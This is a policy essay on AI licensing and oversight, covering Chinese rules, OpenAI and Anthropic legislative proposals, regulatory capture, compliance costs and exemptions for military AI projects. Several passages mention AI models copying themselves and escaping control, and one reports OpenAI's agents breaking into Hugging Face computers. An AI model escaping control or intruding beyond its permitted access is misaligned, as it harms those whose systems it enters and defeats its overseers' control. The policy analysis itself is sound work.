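Other Chinese documents address these dangers, but mostly by setting out principles. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) describes a 2024 safety framework that covers loss of control and a 2025 revision that discusses AI that might "break loose". The government is now turning these principles into rules for AI agents that emphasize keeping decisions in the user's hands. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says that an October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law mentions monitoring and assessing AI risks. The paper also argues that existing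 pre-release assessments could be extended to more severe threats.

The 2026 plans go further but lack detail. In July, Chen reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) that the authorities had started building a safety benchmark for large models, partly to deal with data leaks and false answers. In November, the government announced standards that would cover AI from development through deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). Rules on development could eventually require approval before training, but the reports mention no such requirement and no timetable.

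The courts may act sooner. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes an opinion from the Supreme People's Court under which providers of AI software are liable for harm only if they are at fault. The official commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. This could make companies more cautious about releasing agents, but liability, like a fine, is imposed after the harm is done.

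A Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos would test the approval system. Jie Tang, a cofounder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, predicted in June that one would exist before the end of 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. An opinion article in Compliance Week sets out three choices for Beijing: let the developer publish the weights, release the model in stages through vetted channels, or keep the full version inside the government and give the public a weaker one. The article predicts the second, because officials could use the existing filing system to run a staged release.

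That seems plausible, because the CAC can already examine a model before release and withhold its acceptance, whereas American officials had to rely on an export order and a request in June. But the CAC would need testers who understand hacking and biology, and its staff get little practice in testing for those dangers by reviewing hundreds of chatbots for political content. The exemption for internal use would also have to change, or a model too dangerous to release would still be exempt when used internally.

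## OpenAI's proposals for licensing and the risk of capture by incumbents

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license any AI project "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licenses. OpenAI then had the best-known chatbot in the world, and critics suspected that the company wanted licensing to keep out rivals. They feared regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates rather than the public.

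### The 2023 testimony

Altman wanted models to pass specific safety tests before release, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape, with outside experts checking the results. When Hawley asked about a six-month pause, Altman replied that the important thing was the standards a model had to pass "before training" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). That implies requirements before training as well as before release. But he wanted licenses for the more powerful models he expected later, not for those already on sale.

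Altman's written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), was weaker because it suggested "licensing or registration requirements", which left room for something less than a license.

Altman tried to preempt the charge of self-interest. He said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and asked senators not to slow down startups, independent researchers or open-source projects. Taken at his word, he was asking for regulation that would burden his own company but not most of its rivals.

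OpenAI's proposals would still have required licenses for the rivals closest to catching up with it. Altman expected that only a few companies could afford to build frontier models, and he saw some benefit in that because the government would have fewer to watch. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, supported an FDA-style review but warned that heavy rules could shut out everyone except the largest companies. Hawley said that agencies usually get captured by the companies they regulate, and he preferred to let injured people sue. Four months later, however, he and Blumenthal proposed a licensing body, along with rules against conflicts of interest.

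### OpenAI's retreat from licensing

Little in OpenAI's later lobbying looks like a campaign for a barrier to entry. In June 2023 *Time* reported that the company had urged European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and audits but no license. Fortune (2025) reported that in May 2025 Altman asked the Senate for regulation that "does not slow us down", and the *Washington Post* reported that he also called a requirement for government approval "disastrous" for the American lead.

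In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, discussed earlier, under which the government would test the most capable models before release but could not block their release. The testers could recommend changes. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them, hire an outside auditor every year, and let certified assessors examine models it used only internally. Federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

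The blueprint is stricter than what Altman wanted in 2025 and much looser than what he wanted in 2023. It would suit a company that accepts testing but wants to decide when to release its models. The blueprint doesn't show what Altman intended in 2023. Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, told senators that Altman's fears seemed sincere. OpenAI's interests may also have changed as competitors caught up and federal officials lost their enthusiasm for regulation.

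### Anthropic's proposals for stopping a model

In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California disclosure law that it preferred to the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. By June 2026 the company wanted to "go beyond transparency", according to Quartz (2026).

Anthropic's framework of that month set out several ways to stop a dangerous model. An agency could bar a developer from releasing more models if an outside evaluation was missing or found a significant risk of catastrophe. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse of these powers, Congress might require the agency to go to court, or let it act only on a fixed list of violations.

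In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the Commerce Department block a model only if it persuaded a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The expected harm would also have to meet the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

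The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, lets the Commerce Secretary act first, and the developer must sue to challenge the decision. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. He is probably right about emergencies, since Commerce needed only a letter to stop Fable 5 in June. Requiring officials to go to court first would better protect companies from arbitrary orders, but officials might not have time to wait for a judge.

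Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that people read a circulated bill as what its sponsor is asking for, and concluded that Anthropic would accept a weak compromise. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. In early December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, again asked Congress to regulate frontier developers. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reported that people outside the company responded coolly.

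| Proposal | What the government could do | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Refuse or revoke a license | The model presumably waits |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Test a model and recommend changes | The model goes ahead after the deadline |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Block a model, perhaps through a court | The model goes ahead |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Ask a court to block a model in an emergency | The model goes ahead |

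A Massachusetts proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months (The Information, *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*). Anthropic supported it, while OpenAI and Google opposed it (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*). OpenAI had praised the milder laws of California, New York and Illinois as steps toward a common baseline (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*).

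### When is a regulator captured?

Economists have long suspected that licenses serve the firms that hold them. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A few firms can each gain a lot from a favorable rule, so they organize to get it, while millions of customers each lose too little to resist. Stigler expected that any industry with enough political power would try to keep out newcomers. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since 1938.

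Early and large firms can benefit from regulation even when nobody has captured the regulator, so their success alone doesn't prove capture. Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, showed this in *Protection without Capture* (2004). He modeled an agency that cares about its reputation and learns about a product while it waits. Patients press hardest for the first treatment for a disease, so the agency approves that one quickly and takes longer over later ones. Established firms may also get faster decisions because the agency knows their work.

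In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter test for capture. A critic should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and that the industry intended and worked for that shift. Altman's testimony doesn't meet that test, if only because Congress never created the licensing agency he proposed.

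The most direct evidence on capture in AI comes from *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a RAND-linked study by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues. They interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about what capture would look like and how companies might bring it about. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned information management.

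These experts worried mainly that capture would leave AI unregulated, weakly regulated or regulated with the wrong priorities. Seventeen interviews can't establish how often companies succeed in capturing regulators, and people invited to discuss capture may be quick to see it. Still, the risk in OpenAI's blueprint is better described as weak regulation than as a barrier to entry.

### How licensing could favor the leaders

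#### The cost of compliance

A license application costs large and small firms roughly the same, so it is a heavier burden on small ones. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a "tollbooth" that a startup reaches as it enters the frontier tier.

Suppose a license application takes 40 specialists half a year. At $600,000 each per year, including overhead, their work would cost $12 million. Another $5 million for computing, $2 million for outside auditors and $1 million for the government's review would bring the total to $20 million. Developers don't publish the cost of their training runs, but Ben Cottier, Robi Rahman and colleagues projected in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. For the cheaper runs, the table uses the costs Salvador cites for a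 model as capable as those at the 10^26 threshold in 2024.

| Training run | Cost of the run | Compliance as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model today | $1 billion | 2% |
| Threshold model in 2024 | $150 million | 13% |
| Equally capable model in 2028 | $1 million | 2,000% |

A company that can raise $1 billion for a training run can raise another $20 million to comply with licensing rules. Even if compliance cost five times as much, it would add only 10% to the cost of the run. At today's frontier, the cost of chips keeps out far more companies than the cost of compliance would. Compliance would become a serious barrier later, when small firms could cheaply train models that still needed a license.

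Waiting for a license could cost a newcomer more than applying for one. If a startup with nothing on sale spends $10 million a month on staff and rented chips, the nine-month queue in the earlier example would cost it $90 million. An established developer could keep selling its previous model while it waited.

#### Rules that copy the leaders' methods

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, American state laws and international rules are converging on a requirement that developers publish and follow a safety framework. Leading developers had written such documents before the laws required them, so they could comply with little extra work, while a newcomer would have to write one from scratch.

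Tests could give the leading companies a larger advantage. OpenAI's blueprint would have the government work with developers, using data they supply, to measure how far AI is speeding up AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that whoever defines these measures defines what counts as dangerous, and considers this a more lasting source of influence than the law. The government would find it hard to manage without the companies' expertise, but it could publish its methods, have independent researchers check them and make the final decision itself.

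#### A regulator that needs the industry

An agency that hires evaluators from AI companies may later lose them to the same companies, and an evaluator who hopes for a job at OpenAI has a reason not to annoy it. Collecting fees from the companies it licenses also makes an agency dependent on them, as it does at the FDA.

Private auditors may depend on developers even more. Anthropic's draft bill would let a developer pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and would not require evaluators to be licensed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Stanciuc that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act would license auditors and have Congress's audit office report every year on whether they remained independent, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

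Congress also depends on the industry for advice. Semafor reported in September that frontier developers, along with advocacy groups, were commenting on the Senate leaders' AI bill before the public could read it.

#### Political favor

Officials who can approve or refuse a model can also reward friends and punish critics. The favored companies gain from this, even though they may be serving the government rather than the other way around. The Fable and GPT-5.6 decisions raised the suspicion that officials were rewarding or punishing companies, because no published standard governed either decision. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) noted that the country had no clear answer on who should decide to stop a model or on what evidence.

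Anthropic had already fought the government in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction and rejected what she called the "Orwellian notion" that disagreement could make an American company a potential adversary, Axios reported. In September, however, an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

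Large companies can spend heavily to avoid government disfavor. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). That is little compared with a $1 billion training run, but a small developer would struggle to match it. Spending doesn't guarantee favor, though. The Washington Examiner opinion article *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* points out that Anthropic had lobbied for export controls on AI chips before the government used export controls against it.

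### Small developers and open weights

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licenses could not stop the spread of capable models, because training keeps getting cheaper. They also thought licensing would concentrate the industry and make society more fragile. If most products relied on a few models, one flaw could affect all of them.

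Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the open-source AI group fast.ai, warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing would concentrate power in the companies allowed to build the strongest models. He preferred regulating how people use AI.

Supporters of licensing reply that high thresholds would exempt almost all developers. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A startup that had spent $150 million on its only model would probably be exempt. An income test alone would work less well, because it could miss a company like Safe Superintelligence despite a valuation that *Congress moves at tech pace* puts at $32 billion.

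Exempting small developers spares them the cost of licensing but could leave dangerous models unlicensed. If a model that can help build a biological weapon costs $1 million to train in 2028, its developer will probably fall below any spending threshold. Congress would then have to leave the model unlicensed or impose a $20 million licensing process on a $1 million project. A cheaper review for small developers might help, but a dangerous model needs the same tests whoever built it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore stronger against a license meant to control a capability permanently than against one meant to delay its first appearance.

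Developers that publish their weights face a harder problem, since a regulator could refuse to license the most capable open-weight models simply because nobody can recall them or stop users from removing their safeguards. Companies that sell access to closed models would profit, but as in Carpenter's model, this wouldn't prove that they had captured the regulator. A tiered license, like the one in the April 2024 Senate letter, would at least let developers publish lower-risk models. By contrast, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's blueprint would in practice exempt open weights from its duty to report incidents, because that duty depends on the developer being able to observe how people use a model.

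Public money and employment rules could address the other risks. If Congress paid for reviews, the agency wouldn't need fees from applicants. Anthropic suggests a common industry fund for outside evaluators, random assignment of evaluators to developers, and cooling-off periods before evaluators take other jobs. These measures seem worthwhile for auditors. But a long cooling-off period for government staff could discourage the experts the agency most needs, and without them it would have to trust the companies even more.

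### Would a captured regulator still slow AI?

If companies captured the regulator and weakened its tests, most of the slowdown would disappear, because developers would still have to file applications but would be approved quickly. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study worried about this kind of outcome.

Keeping out rivals, by contrast, would reduce the number of companies taking part but might let the most advanced ones release models faster than under an uncaptured regulator. In the earlier example, the testing center could finish 11 reviews a year but received 15 applications. If four of those came from smaller developers and the cost drove them away, the queue would stop growing and the leaders would get their decisions sooner. Weaker competition could reduce the pressure to hurry, but probably not by much while several large developers remained.

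In theory, capture could also help preserve a slowdown. The airlines Stigler described gained from limits on competition because they could charge more, and companies holding scarce licenses for large training runs might defend the limit on licenses for the same reason. They would be less likely to defend it if foreign developers could keep advancing. When a senator asked in 2023 what could go wrong with a licensing agency, Altman first named the danger that it would slow American companies and let China move ahead.

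## Government AI projects outside domestic licensing

The fear that China would move ahead, which Altman raised in 2023, is also a common argument for letting the US government build advanced AI without a license. Congress could exempt government projects explicitly, or leave them out, perhaps unintentionally, by requiring licenses only for models that are sold or released. Even a project that needs a license can escape review if it is classified and the regulator's staff aren't allowed to know about it.

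These gaps limit how much licensing can slow AI, because work that stops at a company may continue at an agency or under a government contract.

### Military reactors

The NRC licenses power companies' reactors, but not the ones that drive the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. Section 110 of the Atomic Energy Act exempts reactors that the Defense Department acquires for military use with the president's authorization, even when a contractor operates them. It also exempts facilities that companies build or run for the Energy Department under contract.

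Other government reactors do need a license, because the Act counts most agencies as "persons". NIST, the parent agency of the AI testing center CAISI, has an NRC license for its research reactor in Maryland. After the reactor's fuel was damaged in February 2021, the NRC investigated and did not allow a restart until March 2023. Under a 1974 law, even the Energy Department needs a license for some reactors that demonstrate a design for commercial use.

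Naval Reactors, an office shared by the Navy and the Energy Department, oversees the Navy's reactors. It approves designs, trains crews and sets safety rules. Its director serves for eight years. The Energy Department itself reviews most of its reactors. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to check the department's nuclear weapons sites. The board is independent, but the energy secretary can reject its recommendations.

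The Navy reports more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. An experimental Army reactor in Idaho exploded in January 1961, killing its three operators. Neither program needed a civilian license, so the difference probably came more from the quality of internal review and the reactors themselves. The Navy's record is encouraging, but its engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands frontier AI models.

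### The European exclusion

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers companies as well as governments. EU treaties leave national security to the member countries, so the EU had limited power to extend the Act to these systems.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. According to a recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a military system has to comply if someone later uses it for civilian purposes or policing. A company that sells the same system to armies and hospitals has to comply from the start. The Act doesn't require a license for general-purpose models, so the exclusion spares military developers less delay than a similar exclusion would under a licensing law.

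### What the American bills cover

S. 5616, S. 2938, Warner's bill and the FRONTIER Act have no equivalent of section 110. They neither expressly exempt nor expressly cover federal agencies that develop AI. Courts normally assume that "person" in a federal law excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. The Supreme Court relied on that assumption in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), when it held that the Postal Service could not use a procedure for challenging patents that was open to any "person".

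#### S. 5616

The 2024 bill in the U.S. Senate would not require an agency to submit a model that only its own staff used, because the duties to test a model and notify the review office apply to someone seeking to "deploy" it, which means giving access "outside the custody of the developer".

The bill's security standards apply earlier, during development, so they might cover an agency's internal model. But agency staff, like a company's own employees, might not count as the "users in the United States" that a covered model must have. The agency would also have to be a "person", which the bill defines as "an individual or entity". That is broad enough to include an agency, but the bill uses a separate term, "Executive agency", for the departments that help with reviews. Enforcement would also be awkward, because the Attorney General would have to sue another part of the same administration.

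By contrast, a contractor that trains a model for the Pentagon would have to test it and notify the office before delivery, because delivery gives access outside the company's own custody. The bill has no exception for classified models. A company might avoid these requirements by training the model on the agency's computers and arguing that the agency was the developer.

#### S. 2938 and Warner's bill

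Hawley and Blumenthal's U.S. Senate bill covers a "person" who develops an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". An agency that builds a model for itself probably meets neither condition. A company that sells a model to an agency probably meets both, since government purchases are usually commerce, so it would probably have to join the bill's testing program. The tests would be classified, so secrecy would be a weak reason to exempt contractors.

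S. 5061, which Senator Warner introduced on July 21, applies when a "provider" introduces a frontier model into interstate or foreign commerce. The bill does not define "provider". Its provision for sharing intelligence with AI contractors specifies a "non-Federal person", so a court might infer that "provider" includes federal agencies. But an agency that kept its model for its own use would not be introducing it into commerce. A sale to the Pentagon might count, though the section's heading refers to access "before public release", which suggests that Warner was thinking of public products.

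#### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives bill comes closest to an express exemption. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". A company that supplied a hacking model to the military would not have to manage the risk of damage from a lawful military cyberattack, but it would still have to manage the model's other risks.

It is harder to tell whether the exclusion covers a model that escapes control during a lawful military project. The government could argue that the risk came from its lawful activity. A critic could reply that the escape was the model's behavior, which no official had authorized. The answer would determine whether the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk.

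The Act defines a developer as an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which doesn't clearly include or exclude government agencies. The heavier duties, such as yearly audits, apply only to developers with revenue above $50 million. An agency funded by Congress would have trouble meeting that threshold, but a large contractor could meet it easily. The definition could have been as explicit about agencies as the Act's limits on the government's power to restrict models, which name every "department, agency, officer, or employee", including the president.

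The Act deals with secrecy fairly well. A company that supplies a model confidentially for national security reasons can postpone publishing its report on the model, but must still send the report to the regulator, the Commerce Department, by the time it delivers the model.

The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9925* (2026). Neither committee oversees the military. This is more evidence, though weak, that the sponsors mainly had civilian AI in mind.

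#### H.R. 10538

The summary by Sanders and Casar has the broadest wording, under which "no person or entity" could develop or deploy superintelligence. Because the ban covers development, keeping a model secret or internal would not avoid it. But the summary doesn't mention agencies, the military or contractors, and its "corporate death penalty" for entities makes little sense for a government body such as the Army.

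The sponsors' reasons for the bill don't settle the question either. Axios reported that Sanders objects to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", which is not an argument against a government project. But his office also describes the danger as machines that "humans cannot control", and such machines would be just as dangerous in a military laboratory.

| Bill | Decisive words | Agency's own internal model | Model a company supplies to an agency |
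|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | "outside the custody of the developer" | No review before use | Testing and notice, with a possible veto |
| S. 2938 | "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| Warner's bill | "introduces into interstate or foreign commerce" | Probably not covered | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act | "lawful activity of the Federal Government" | Unclear, but probably free of the heavier duties | Covered, except for risks from lawful government activity |
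| H.R. 10538 (summary) | "no person or entity" | Unclear | Banned if superintelligent |

### Would work move to the government?

In the earlier example of a 3-month wait before each new model, an exempt government project that worked at the same speed as a company would finish six models for every four that the company finished. But the government would have trouble working at that speed because most engineers who build frontier models work for companies. Agencies also buy models from those companies. For now, exempting only in-house projects would probably have a small effect.

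A long pause could change that. If H.R. 10538 paused frontier training at companies for 30 months but did not bind agencies, a federal project could hire engineers who had no frontier models to work on and rent chips that companies couldn't use for large training runs. It might then be the only American project allowed to train models above the threshold.

Exempting contractors would weaken licensing much sooner, because a training gate would work like a release gate for any company with a suitable contract. Suppose a law requires approval before training but exempts work for the Defense Department. The developer of Heron, the hypothetical model that turned out to be good at hacking, signs a contract to build a military version and starts training immediately. It later applies to release a civilian version. The regulator can refuse, but the model has already been trained, and the company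 may already be using it for research.

The companies that licensing would affect most are well placed to get government AI contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A small developer would find it harder to get one. A company can also lose the government's favor, as Anthropic did in its later dispute with the Pentagon.

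Some test reactors are already exempt from licensing in a similar way. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to let companies test reactors outside its national laboratories under the department's authority, aiming to have three running by July 4, 2026. That August the department chose 11 projects, which didn't need a Nuclear Regulatory Commission license for the tests. The companies still need one for commercial plants, but they can use the test data in their applications.

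Congress could discourage this by requiring a license for every training run above the threshold, whoever the customer was. It could also ban companies from using an exempt model for any work outside the contract, though that would be hard to enforce because the engineers would remember what they had learned.

### Secrecy and accidents

In December 1949 the government deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine from its Hanford plutonium site in Washington State in a secret experiment. People living downwind did not find out until 1986, when the Energy Department made the documents public.

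Environmental laws now apply to federal sites, but secrecy can still keep inspection results from the public. In the 1990s, workers at a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, sued over the burning of hazardous waste, which they believed had made them ill. The Environmental Protection Agency inspected the base, but President Clinton exempted it from disclosing classified information, and the courts dismissed the workers' case to protect state secrets.

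An AI accident in a classified project could be just as hard to learn about. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the evaluator METR published an investigation within weeks, and other developers could check for the same problem. If a military model broke into a company's computers, the victim might never learn where the attack came from.

The FRONTIER Act would help with contractors by requiring them to report a loss of control to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. This duty doesn't depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. But the Act includes no guidance for incidents that are classified.

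### When the tester is also a user

Under Warner's U.S. Senate bill, companies would give their models' weights to the NSA, which tests security but also spies on foreign computer networks. A model that is dangerous because it can break into computers would be useful for that spying. The bill does not prohibit the NSA from keeping the weights after its tests or using the model in its own operations.

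The NSA might also want to keep a weakness in an AI system secret. Federal agencies already have a process for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret to use for spying. Warner's bill would require them to study whether that process can handle weaknesses in AI systems. If the process covered AI, the government could find a way around a model's safeguards and decide not to tell the developer.

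S. 2938 creates a similar conflict because the Energy Department would test companies' models while its own national laboratories developed AI. The department would also draw up options for controlling superintelligence, including "potential nationalization", so it could end up owning models it had tested. It might approve a model too easily because it wanted to use that model, or recommend restrictions that left the department with the best version.

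The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear reactors until 1974, when Congress split it up to separate the two roles and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI law could similarly keep testing separate from the agencies that use the models, or at least require testers to delete the weights when they finish.

### The case for exemptions

A license application for a military model would reveal what the model can do and where it is weak. More people would have to know these secrets, and a foreign government could learn something useful even from a published refusal. Commanders facing a cyberattack also can't wait 90 days for permission to update the model that defends their networks. Supporters of exemptions also point out that China's military will keep developing AI while an American regulator reviews applications.

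These are good reasons to let an agency use or update an existing model quickly in an emergency. They are less convincing for a large training run, which takes months and which an agency plans well in advance. CAISI already tests some models in classified settings, so secrecy doesn't rule out outside review. A model that nobody can control is also dangerous whether a company or the Army built it.

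An exemption might also worsen foreign competition. The Sanders–Casar bill would make a worldwide ban on superintelligence a goal of American policy, and China would be unlikely to accept a ban that left the American military free to continue developing it.

### Who could review exempt projects?

An office modeled on Naval Reactors could review military AI from inside the government. It would need its own experts, a director who is hard to remove, and the power to stop a training run. Without that power, it would resemble the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which depends on others to act on its advice. Warner's bill offers a way to bring in experts from outside the government. They would serve on its AI risk board, and the Commerce Department would sponsor all board members for top-secret clearances. The board would design tests and recommend good practices for AI developers, but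 Congress could also let it examine classified projects.

Inspectors general, the auditors inside each large department, can investigate accidents and broken rules, but usually only after the department has decided to build a model. The defense secretary can stop an investigation to protect national security, but must then explain the decision to Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others, so inspectors general also have limited independence.

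Members of Congress could oversee secret projects through the armed services and intelligence committees, which control budgets and already receive classified briefings. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill in March that relies partly on congressional oversight. It would ban the Defense Department from using AI to launch a nuclear weapon or to monitor people in the United States without an individual legal basis, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. The defense secretary could waive a separate limit on autonomous lethal force, but would have to notify Congress within five days. Classified annexes to these notices could keep important details from the public, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026).

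In June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. Its stated purpose is the "secure and accountable use" of AI by the Defense Department, so, like Slotkin's bill, it seems to be about how the department uses AI rather than whether the department should need a license to train it.

Other lawmakers want the Pentagon to move faster on AI. An amendment proposed the same month in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have the Pentagon's AI office turn AI research into working military systems and prepare for artificial general intelligence.

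The Clean Air Act is a model for a stronger approach. Federal facilities must follow it as private ones do, but the president can exempt a particular pollution source for a year at a time if the country's "paramount interest" requires it. The president must report these exemptions to Congress. An AI law could require a license for the government's own training runs, have reviewers with security clearances examine them, and let the president exempt a named project for a year, so that the government would have to justify each exemption.

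Presidents might still renew exemptions automatically. Clinton exempted the Groom Lake base under a similar clause in the hazardous waste law. That exemption also lasted only a year, but he and his successors kept renewing it. Congress could prevent this by requiring its own approval before any AI project could be exempt for a second year.
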